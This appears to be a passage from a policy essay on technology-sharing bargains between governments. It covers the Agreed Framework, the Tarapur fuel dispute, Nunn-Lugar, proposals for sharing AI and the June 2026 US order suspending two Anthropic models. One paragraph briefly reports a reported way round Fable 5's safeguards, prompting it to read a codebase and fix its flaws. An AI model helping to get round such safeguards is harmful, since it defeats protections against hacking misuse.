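Now suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the giver cuts the recipient off for good, and that the recipient has dismantled its programme and cannot restart it. The promised payments are then worth only x ÷ 0.28, so the recipient needs 0.98 a year. A giver that intends to keep its word will pay at most 0.45, so the bargain fails. A giver that also expected the cut-off could agree to 0.98, because it would count on avoiding the later payments, but few governments would hand over nearly everything in dispute on that basis. Even if a giver that intends to keep its word offers its maximum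 of 0.45, the recipient should refuse if it thinks the yearly risk is above about 3%.

The risk of being cut off matters much less if the recipient can restart its programme. It would then be back where it began, with an option worth 3.5, and 0.35 a year is again enough. The recipient therefore wants to keep its programme idle but intact, while the giver wants it dismantled.

The cost of building weapons also affects whether there is anything to bargain over. If weapons were free, the recipient would demand 0.45, and the giver would gain nothing by paying. If they cost more than 4.5, the recipient would not build them even without a payment. This is a reason to combine offers with export controls, which make weapons more expensive. The simple bargain leaves out war. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) explains that a giver that expects to lose a lot may threaten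 to attack instead of paying, and that this threat usually works in Spaniel's basic model because the recipient cannot build in secret.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In March 1993 North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had a small reactor at Yongbyon that could make about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year, and it was building two larger ones. According to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, experts expected the larger reactors to produce another 200 kilograms a year, enough for about 50 bombs.

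The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant within a month, with inspectors monitoring the freeze. The United States agreed to arrange for two light-water reactors, whose plutonium is harder to use in weapons, and for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. The text, in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), required North Korea to account fully for its past nuclear work before the key nuclear parts arrived, and to finish dismantling its old reactors when the new ones were complete.

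This order suited North Korea, which was afraid of being abandoned, because it could keep its old reactors for years as insurance. But the United States made its own side of the deal less dependable. State Department officials told the GAO that they chose a non-binding agreement to keep the flexibility to respond to North Korea's behaviour. Congress never voted on the deal but had to fund it every year, and in November 1994 the Republicans, many of whom disliked it, won control of both houses.

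Each side kept some of its promises.

| Promise | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze plutonium production | North Korea | Kept until December 2002 |
| Account fully for past nuclear work | North Korea | Never done |
| Carry out the 1992 agreement with South Korea, which barred uranium enrichment | North Korea | Sought enrichment technology in secret |
| 500,000 tonnes of oil a year | United States | Mostly delivered, often months late |
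| Two reactors, with a target date of 2003 | United States | First concrete poured in August 2002, project cancelled in 2006 |
| Lower barriers to trade within three months | Both | Main easing of American sanctions came in June 2000 |

The oil came through the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), a consortium that the United States, South Korea and Japan founded in 1995. KEDO relied on voluntary contributions. It fell behind on its deliveries and went $47 million into debt, which a U.S. Senate subcommittee later examined. In some months KEDO sent nothing, and in October 1996 it sent 103,500 tonnes to ports that could barely store it. After 1996 it missed the October deadline two years in a row. When KEDO finally gave North Korea a delivery schedule in February 1999, it said the timing depended on foreign legislatures, according to the GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*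 (1999). KEDO put meters in the seven plants that burned the oil but could not monitor the storage tanks, and the State Department thought perhaps 5% of the oil had gone to unauthorised uses.

The reactors fell much further behind. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of their cost, which was more than $4 billion. Progress slowed after North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan in August 1998, and by 2002 nobody expected the first reactor before 2008. North Korea had reason to complain, but it was also delaying the project. Inspectors needed at least three years to check its nuclear history, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Another KEDO delay* reports that North Korea would not let them begin. The deal allowed this, because it required full compliance only once a significant part of the project was complete. Each government could therefore wait for the other to act first,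 and the deal set no deadline for either.

In the summer of 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was trying to build an enrichment plant. According to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, they thought the plant was at least three years from operating but might eventually make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year. American officials raised this in Pyongyang that October and said afterwards that the North Koreans had admitted it, which North Korea denied. John Bolton, a senior State Department official who opposed the Agreed Framework, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for".

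The deal then collapsed within two months. KEDO suspended the oil shipments in November. North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart its reactor, expelled the inspectors on 31 December and said on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, estimates with Serbin that North Korea's nuclear material could have made no weapons in 2000, 4 to 6 in 2008 and about 45 in 2020, with large uncertainties (Hecker and Serbin 2021, *North Korea Hinge Points*).

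In *Hinge Points*, Hecker and Serbin blame Washington for much of this. They think that North Korea pursued weapons and diplomacy at the same time, and that the Bush administration gave up a working freeze on plutonium because of an enrichment programme that was years from producing anything. Defenders of the decision can reply that North Korea was cheating while still receiving oil, and had given no sign that it would ever dismantle its reactors. Both points seem right. The public record does not show whether the secret programme was insurance against an unreliable partner or whether North Korea had intended all along to keep a route to the bomb.

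But the way the deal ended seems a clear mistake. Stopping the oil shipments was the strongest sanction the United States had under the agreement, and North Korea could respond by restarting a reactor that had stood ready for eight years. Spaniel (2019), in *Arms Treaties and the Changing Credibility of Preventive War*, argues that a state has a particular incentive to build weapons when its rival cannot credibly attack it now but may be able to later. That describes North Korea's position that winter fairly well, since President Bush had named it part of an "axis of evil" and American forces were preparing to invade Iraq.

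The freeze still achieved a good deal before 2002. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, thought North Korea could otherwise have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes North Korea would have finished two large reactors roughly on schedule. But preventing even a fraction of that number would have been a large benefit for the $222 million that the oil had cost by July 1999.

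### Fuel for Tarapur

In the dispute over India's Tarapur power station, the United States stopped supplying fuel even though India had kept its agreement on the station. Under that 1963 agreement, General Electric built the station's two reactors, and the United States promised to supply enriched uranium for them until 1993. India accepted inspectors there. The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from the Cirus reactor, which the agreement did not cover.

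Congress decided that India should not keep receiving American fuel while parts of its nuclear programme were closed to inspectors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 barred nuclear exports to countries that had not put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards by March 1980. India regarded the law as a change to a signed contract. President Carter had hoped that India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, would accept the safeguards, but Sarkar (2019), in *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"*, judges that Carter's 1978 visit to India achieved little of substance.

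In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license shipments of about 38 tonnes of nuclear fuel to India, and President Carter overruled it. According to ThePrint, he called half a dozen senators to save the sale, which survived in the Senate by two votes.

The record of the U.S. Senate (1980) hearings shows how much leverage India had over its supplier. Tarapur's used fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. That was enough for more than a hundred bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb of 8 kilograms a weapon, although plutonium from power reactors is harder to use. India maintained that it could do as it liked with the plutonium if the United States stopped supplying fuel. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor and former Pentagon official, called the plutonium "a kind of hostage" and the Indian position blackmail. He added that continuing to supply fuel would not solve the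 problem, because India would be free of the agreement in 1993 anyway.

The two governments settled the matter in 1982 by agreeing that France would supply the fuel and that inspections would continue. French uranium arrived the following May. India kept Tarapur under IAEA safeguards even after the original agreement expired, so, as far as anyone outside India knows, the plutonium stayed out of its weapons programme.

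Business India (1993) reported that an American embargo on spare parts had cut the output of each reactor from 210 to 160 megawatts. But India never agreed to inspections of all its facilities, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. A threat to cut off fuel had worked much better on Taiwan in 1977. Taiwan also depended on the United States for its defence, while India could defend itself and had another supplier.

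The dispute also had a lasting effect on trust. India put most of its effort into reactors that run on natural uranium, which it could mine at home. When the Bush administration offered to resume nuclear trade in 2005, Indian negotiators wanted protection against another cut-off, and the 2007 agreement committed the United States to help India build up a reserve of fuel. By then the United States had largely given up its earlier demand. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* records that the main nuclear exporters exempted India from some of their rules in September 2008, although India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept part of its programme closed to inspectors.

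American lawmakers may still have been right to stop the fuel. Continued supply would have shown other countries that a nuclear test had no lasting consequences, and several senators at the hearings worried more about those countries than about India. The cut-off may have discouraged some of them from testing, but it did not change India's policy, and it gave later recipients a reason to doubt long-term American supply contracts.

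### Sharing only what makes a rival safer

Some technology makes a rival less dangerous without making it much stronger. A *permissive action link* is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code, so that a rogue officer or a thief cannot use it. The United States began fitting these locks to some of its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. It stood to benefit if the Soviet Union did the same, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a nuclear war.

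In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when governments share technology of this kind. He compared four American decisions about sharing it with the Soviet Union in 1961–63, China in the 1990s, Pakistan around and after its 1998 nuclear tests, and Russia after the Cold War.

Between 1961 and 1963 the Kennedy administration let the Soviet Union know that the locks existed, what they were for and roughly how they worked. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech in December 1962, and American experts discussed them with Soviet scientists. The United States did not hand over hardware or detailed designs. The information it shared was probably enough, because the early locks were fairly simple and Soviet weapons engineers could build their own once they understood why the locks were useful.

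Later safety systems are much harder to pass on. The more advanced locks sit deep inside the warhead and have to fit its design, and making them work takes tacit knowledge. Ding argues that such knowledge moves only when experts from the two countries work together closely for a long time. This is risky because a scientist who explains how a lock protects a warhead may reveal how the warhead works, or how to defeat the lock. Governments are therefore more willing to share complex safety technology when their laboratories have cooperated before and learned what they can safely discuss.

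Russia is Ding's example of successful sharing. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992 and later worked together on protecting nuclear material and warheads. Contacts with Chinese laboratories also began in the 1990s but were much more limited, and they ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. The United States did not share its advanced locks with China. It gave Pakistan training and equipment such as fences and detectors, but again withheld the technology that goes inside a warhead. Pakistani officials also feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

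Four cases cannot fully separate the effects of technical cooperation from those of politics. American relations with Russia were unusually good in the 1990s, which made both laboratory cooperation and technology sharing easier. Ding's argument is still persuasive on the narrower point that political goodwill is not enough to share complex systems, because someone also has to teach the recipient. The Bucy panel ranked close teaching as the most dangerous way to share military technology, but Ding's argument suggests it may be the only way to share some safety technology.

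Safety technology can also have military uses, because a government that trusts the locks on its weapons may spread them more widely or keep more of them ready to fire. For this reason, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that Washington might do better to avoid technical cooperation with Beijing and discuss matters such as risk management and incident reporting. That would better protect American secrets, but if Ding is right, it would leave the two countries less able to share anything complicated later. RAND partly agrees, concluding that cooperation in a crisis may depend on contacts experts have already built.

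Those contacts are hard to maintain. China and the United States jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. NTI reports that it held unofficial talks at the centre in July 2026 to keep experts in touch.

### Help to Russia after 1991

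When the Soviet Union broke up, its roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads were spread across several new countries that could barely pay their soldiers and scientists. In November 1991 Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The programme was named after the senators who proposed it, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

Most of the help was a service or a piece of equipment for a particular job. The Pentagon paid contractors to cut up missiles and submarines, and supplied railway cars, secure storage and armoured blankets for warheads in transit. American officials could visit sites to check that Russia was using the equipment as agreed. Over about twenty years the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 long-range land-based missiles and 33 submarines. Critics in Congress objected that it freed Russian money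 for new weapons. That may be partly true, but without the help, Russia in the 1990s would more likely have left the old weapons rusting in poorly guarded depots than paid to dismantle them.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent all the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia by the end of 1996. Ukraine's deal used small matching steps. In January 1994, the Ukrainian, Russian and American presidents signed a statement that gave both sides ten months to act. Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would send back at least 200 warheads. This exchange worked. Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but those promises had no schedule and no penalty for breaking them. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, so it is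 uncertain whether keeping them would have protected it, but other governments considering disarmament have noticed what happened.

The United States also bought uranium from Russian warheads. Under an agreement of February 1993, Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and sell it as fuel for American power stations. Weapons uranium is about 90% uranium-235, and reactor fuel is usually under 5%, so the 500 tonnes became more than 14,000 tonnes of fuel. American monitors watched the process in Russian plants, and Russian monitors could check that the fuel was going to civilian use in the United States.

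The purchase nearly broke down in the late 1990s. The American buyer was becoming a private company, uranium prices had fallen, and the two sides could not agree on who would pay for the natural uranium in the deal. Congress provided $325 million to rescue the deal. Deliveries then continued despite disputes between Moscow and Washington over the wars in Kosovo, Iraq and Georgia, and the last shipment reached the United States in December 2013. Russia earned about $17 billion from uranium that could have made about 20,000 warheads, and for much of the period this uranium supplied about a tenth of American electricity.

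Neither programme made Russia a lasting partner. In 2012 Russia said it would not renew the Nunn-Lugar agreement, which expired in June 2013. Some work continued under a narrower arrangement until Russia ended most of it in December 2014, after seizing Crimea. American power companies had also come to rely on Russian enrichment, and Congress banned imports of Russian reactor fuel only in 2024, with exceptions allowed until 2028. But the quarrel with Russia could not undo the dilution of the warhead uranium or the scrapping of the submarines.

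### Which designs held up best

The uranium purchase was the most durable of these arrangements, largely because each shipment was a nearly complete exchange. If either government had withdrawn in 2003, Russia would have kept the money for about eight years of deliveries and the United States would have kept the fuel. The Agreed Framework, by contrast, left the biggest steps on both sides, the reactors and the dismantling, until the end, so both governments had years to lose patience before they received most of what they had bargained for.

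A continuing supply gives the supplier leverage only if the recipient needs it and cannot easily replace it. American fuel met both conditions in Taiwan but not in India. The supplier must also be able to keep delivering as well as to stop. KEDO's late oil shipments weakened the American position with North Korea, because a recipient that doubts the next delivery will come has less to lose by cheating.

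Inspection worked well at the sites it covered. North Korea produced no plutonium at Yongbyon while inspectors were there, and India's used fuel from Tarapur stayed where it was supposed to be. But both countries worked on weapons at other sites. An agreement that covers a single site can still be worth having if that site is the quickest route to a weapon, but the giver should expect the recipient to look for another route.

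The deals with Russia also had a narrower goal, which was to destroy particular weapons and secure particular materials. Russia could do that without becoming democratic, joining an alliance or liking the United States. Another reason these deals were easier than the bargain with North Korea is that Russia was giving up weapons it no longer needed and could not afford to guard, and it kept thousands more for its own defence. North Korea was supposed to give up its only route to a bomb, so it had far more to fear from a broken promise. None of the arrangements in these cases removed that fear for a state that felt threatened by the giver and had nothing else to protect it.

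## What is proposed for AI, and what governments do now

Most proposals for sharing AI between governments resemble the bargains that the United States struck with North Korea and Russia. One side would provide chips, models or money, and the other would accept limits on what it builds or sells. Governments already share a lot of AI, but mostly on other terms. Some of it is a *gift*, for which the recipient owes nothing specific, but more is a *sale*, for which the recipient pays money. A few deals are also *bargains*, because the recipient must change its policies to receive the technology.

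### Access in exchange for safety rules

*Chips for Peace* (2024), a proposal by the AI policy lawyer Cullen O'Keefe named after Atoms for Peace, calls for a coalition of the United States and its allies. Members would promise to regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and stop countries outside the coalition from undercutting either effort. The coalition would have leverage because its members control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. The shared benefits would help offset the cost of regulation, so that countries would gain more by joining than by staying out.

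Justen, who cited the Marshall Plan as a precedent, would make different offers to allies and competitors. Allies that matter to the chip industry, such as Taiwan, would get money and more American protection. In return, they would keep supplying the United States and tighten their export controls. A competitor such as China would get specialised AI for defence, for example against cyberattacks or biological weapons. In return, it would have to stop some kinds of dangerous AI development and not steal American models.

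The United States could limit its risk by offering China a model one to three generations old, running it on American computers, monitoring its use or slowing it down. But Justen doubts that such limited help would persuade China to give up its most advanced AI work, and thinks the United States might also have to share power.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies jointly build the most advanced models. Belfield expects that by 2030 one training run could need a data centre that draws 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. Allies would share the cost and contribute chips, energy and researchers. The United States would probably make the final decisions after consulting its allies.

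Members could use the finished models over the internet. Alternatively, the project could send copies to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the models for local users while inspectors checked that nobody copied them or made them dangerous. Belfield compares this to an enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations. He would exclude China because of the risk of spying, which would leave it at a lasting disadvantage. In return, he would offer it evidence that the project was not a threat, such as edited safety assessments and perhaps inspections.

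Dennis and colleagues consider tying access to compliance with safety protocols, which might also reduce the pressure on competing states to race. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on poorer countries. It combines redistributing AI's economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading.

| Proposal | Who would receive something | What they would receive | What they would do in return |
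|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Members of an American-led coalition | Chips and a share of AI's benefits | Regulate advanced AI and restrict exports to outsiders |
| Justen | Allies | Money, protection and monitored models | Supply chips and tighten export controls |
| Justen | Competitors | Defensive AI, and possibly some power | Stop dangerous development and theft |
| Dennis and colleagues | Partners, and possibly competitors | Resources, access or money | Follow safety protocols |
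| Belfield | Allies | Use of shared models, or licensed copies | Contribute money, chips and energy, and keep the models secure |
| Belfield | Adversaries | Evidence about the project | Nothing specific |
| Adan and colleagues | Poorer countries | Money, technology and training | Help keep dangerous capabilities from spreading |

Poorer countries have the least to bargain with. Belfield notes that rich countries would suffer if someone misused AI in a poorer one, so they have a reason to offer something, but he leaves open how much leverage this gives poorer countries.

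### The moral claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh start from what people are owed, whether or not the giver gets anything back. One of their examples is obstetric forceps. The Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, developed them in the early 1600s and kept them secret for generations to protect their business, while mothers and babies elsewhere died in difficult births. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its 1959 three-point seat belt design for free.

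The paper gives five arguments for sharing. Technology can help secure human rights, including those to food and health care. Sharing it can do an enormous amount of good that would otherwise be wasted. Nobody chooses where they are born, so it seems unfair for birthplace to decide who benefits. Inventors build on knowledge that people around the world have accumulated. The rules of the global economy have also contributed to the inequality that already exists when new technologies arrive.

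Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that the human rights argument has gaps. It may apply only to technologies that meet basic needs, it doesn't settle whether companies have duties as well as governments, and it weakens once people have enough. They also think that most ordinary uses of AI are not yet necessary for securing rights. Their case therefore depends on all five arguments together.

If the paper is right, there is a moral objection to conditional offers, because the claim to AI's benefits belongs to individuals, including people whose governments are rivals of the United States or refuse to sign a safety agreement. A farmer in such a country would lose out because of a decision she had no part in. Some conditions may still be justified, since the paper also predicts that governments will need to control the risks of many advanced technologies. But it is much easier to justify withholding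 a model that could help someone make a weapon than one that diagnoses tuberculosis.

### Dependence on the giver

Many governments worry more about relying on foreign AI than about missing out on AI. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use sharing to pressure a weaker one into policies against the weaker state's interests. Even without such pressure, most countries might end up running their public services on foreign systems they have little influence over.

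This objection is hard to answer because the controls that make sharing safer for the supplier also make it riskier for the recipient. A supplier that can monitor a model and switch it off can stop a criminal from misusing it, but can also cut off a hospital during a trade dispute. With an open-weight model, the hospital could keep running its own copy, but the supplier would have no way to shut off the criminal's.

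Few countries can avoid the choice by building everything themselves. The United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing power, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Even those two depend on others for parts of the supply chain (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*). Kerry recommends that governments decide which dependencies they can accept and manage those. The advice is sensible but assumes that suppliers behave predictably.

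### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign-national employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To ensure compliance, the company turned both models off for everyone.

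Americans therefore lost access too, although the order was not aimed at them. Most of the people affected lost Fable, which Anthropic had released widely that week. The company had already limited Mythos, a more powerful model, to selected users because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic's older models kept working.

The order did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards that involved asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order letting companies volunteer their models for government review before release, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest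 AI models offline* (2026).

Access came back in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department cleared Mythos for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). It dropped the licence requirement for both Mythos and Fable in a June 30 letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide on July 1, while Mythos stayed limited to approved organisations, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. Anthropic said it would give federal officials its most advanced models to test before release.

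Other governments responded quickly. The European Commission said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, The Decoder reported. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said a country's AI capability was now the central question for national security. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. At the G7 summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned against "non-cooperation between democracies", according to the Grenada Chronicle.

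Some of this response began before the order. On June 3 the European Commission proposed laws to strengthen the EU's chip and cloud industries, aiming to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Nolan reports that the Commission had not decided how to finance the plan, and that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control. The shutdown gave Europe a reason to spend more, but Europe still lacked the money and the companies to replace American models soon.

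The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a more sympathetic account of the order. It argues that Washington was probably not trying to cut Europe off, and that the order affected foreign users because export control was the only legal tool officials had at hand. Americans lost the models too, which supports this reading. But a hospital in Manchester or Lyon that relied on Fable would have lost access whatever the motive.

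Kerry thinks the damage could last much longer than the shutdown. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013 when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, and he recalls that Europeans remained distrustful even after the Obama administration changed its rules. The comparison is imperfect, because Snowden revealed a programme that had run for years, while the order lasted 18 days. But the order showed that even close allies could lose access overnight. Under Belfield's plan, a British licensee with its own copy of a model could at least have kept using it while the two governments argued.

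### What the United States sells

The main American programme, which President Trump set up in July 2025, aims to sell complete packages of chips, models, software and security abroad. The order creating it allows for government loans and guarantees. Official documents now call AI "super intelligence", or SI. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new office as the main national gateway for these exports.

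In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups of companies whose exports will get priority reviews, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Applications for particular foreign deals were due to open on November 30, according to the Chinese news service 财联社 (*美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*, 2026). The programme had therefore barely started by December.

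Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the US government will use the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The programme would then spread little additional technology, and the United States would get little in return for its help. They want officials to use it to pursue American foreign policy goals, which would make it more of an exchange.

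The deals with Gulf states already have some features of a bargain. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it was building with American chips, and to bring its security rules closer to American ones. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. In November 2026 it announced a similar partnership with Qatar, which will allow exports worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

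The US government can ask for such terms because Gulf buyers need an American licence for advanced chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips sent there would end up in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), qualifying American-owned buyers in the five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor can install in Brazil without one, a difference that governments worried about dependence will probably notice.

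The United States also cooperates with its closest partners on supply. Kerry counts 24 governments in Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply chain for AI, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and India. Members agree to coordinate their policies, so it is a bargain between friendly governments. In August 2026 the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

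### Chips for China

The United States mainly denies AI technology to China but allows some sales. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which was a generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department's rule of January 2026 capped the sales at half the volume sold to American customers and required independent tests of the chips in the United States. Chinese officials at first held up purchases, reportedly because they wanted companies to use Chinese chips, which suggests that a recipient may turn down technology it wants if it fears becoming dependent on it.

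This sale to a rival differed from the bargain Justen has in mind because China paid money and made no promise about how it would develop AI. The conditions covered who could use the chips and how many Nvidia could ship, but did not limit China's own AI programme.

The November 2026 rule also limits Chinese companies' use of advanced chips rented in other countries' data centres. Renting lets them use the chips without importing any, and BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop them from getting around the restrictions this way. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide companies based in China with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, so small rentals remain possible. Data centres that already exceed this limit have 90 days to get a licence.

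The same rule formally scrapped most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including an export category for model weights. But five months earlier, the department had used export controls to shut down two models. Companies and foreign governments may find it hard to tell which models the US government will restrict next.

### What China and the United Nations offer

China presents its offers as help for developing countries. In 2024 it promised ten AI training courses, mainly for those countries, by the end of 2025. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and its partners have since agreed to found in Shanghai. The training is a gift with no published conditions, although China may hope for diplomatic support and customers in return. The organisation is too new to judge by its results.

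DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies give away many open-weight models, which are more immediately useful. They have commercial reasons to do this, since open models attract developers and customers for their other services. But a foreign government that has downloaded a model does not have to worry that Beijing will switch it off, which is a considerable attraction after June 2026.

At the United Nations, more than 140 countries backed a Chinese resolution in July 2024 on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. Dennis and colleagues had suggested that the dialogue could become the place to negotiate benefit sharing, because it includes the intended recipients.

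The UN has much less to give than the United States or China. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion for a fund that would give developing countries skills, data and computing power. The Qatar deal alone covers several times that amount. The fund would depend on voluntary contributions from governments and companies. Washington has shown little interest in a larger UN role. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

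### Aims and practice

The Trump administration says it wants the whole world to adopt American AI, but it promotes exports through one set of offices and restricts them through another. It announced the first export packages in the same week as the new licence requirements for Brazil and Southeast Asia. Both policies can make sense, because a chip smuggled on to China does not benefit the buyer either. But Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned in June that sudden restrictions discourage foreign governments from building their future on American AI. Kerry counts about 46 governments already paying for their own AI projects.

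Most sharing in December 2026 is commercial, and governments direct it mainly at friendly or uncommitted countries. The H200 sales are an exception because they were meant for a declared rival, and open-weight models reach friends and rivals alike. Neither involves a promise about safety. In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which is closer to what the proposals call for, but it carries information, not chips or models.

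The closest thing to a working bargain is with G42, a company in a state friendly to the United States. G42 removed Chinese equipment from its data centres to reassure Washington, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under security terms that both governments supported. G42 gave up a supplier it could replace, but no government has publicly agreed to give up its own advanced AI programme in exchange for another country's technology.

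## Which lessons carry over to AI

Governments have not yet tested a bargain over advanced AI, so anyone judging the proposals has to reason from other technologies. The most popular choice is nuclear technology, which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn consider a bad one for three reasons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). First, AI has uses across the whole economy, while the use of nuclear fission that matters most in world politics is a weapon. Second, suppliers can withhold the plutonium or enriched uranium a bomb needs, and AI has no ingredient that is as easy to control. Third, the military value of AI rises gradually as it improves, whereas even a single crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner.

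Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls on AI can buy time but cannot stop it from spreading. They would rather model AI rules on those of bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology everyone already has. Promises about AI are also harder to enforce because its value comes gradually. India's 1974 nuclear test showed how it had used its plutonium, but a state that breaks a promise about AI may never do anything as visible.

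Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, answers this kind of criticism in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that they often use it in ways that don't require the two technologies to be very similar. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, some look for mistakes to avoid, and some cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to get bold proposals considered now. Learning that a policy worked for uranium but would fail for software is still useful. The Baruch Plan, for example, is a warning against asking a rival to accept rules that would lock in the proposer's lead.

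These positions are fairly compatible, since Horowitz and Kahn mainly object to copying nuclear controls and Hatz mainly defends learning from them. The objection that AI is too general also applies less to the other precedents, because trucks, machine tools and transistors had uses throughout the economy too. Governments argued about sharing them for that reason.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with four technologies. The table shows the features Vermeer thinks matter most for controlling each.

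| Technology | Security or safety risks | High barriers to developing it | Physical parts that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Falling over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes |

Encryption is the most discouraging precedent. The US government tried to restrict exports of encryption software, but the algorithms spread anyway, and American free-speech law made it doubtful that the government could stop people from publishing them. Vermeer therefore warns against any policy that depends heavily on controlling software or model weights (a model's trained parameters).

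Genetic engineering is a more encouraging precedent. In the 1970s scientists voluntarily paused some experiments on recombinant DNA, and researchers everywhere observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California to agree on how to resume the experiments. But these researchers were a small group who agreed about the danger, while AI developers disagree about the danger of AI.

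Vermeer concludes that the right precedent depends on the kind of AI. A system that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can find might suit nuclear-style controls, while a low-risk system might need little more control than the internet did. It therefore makes sense to check each condition behind past successes separately.

### Civil and dangerous uses

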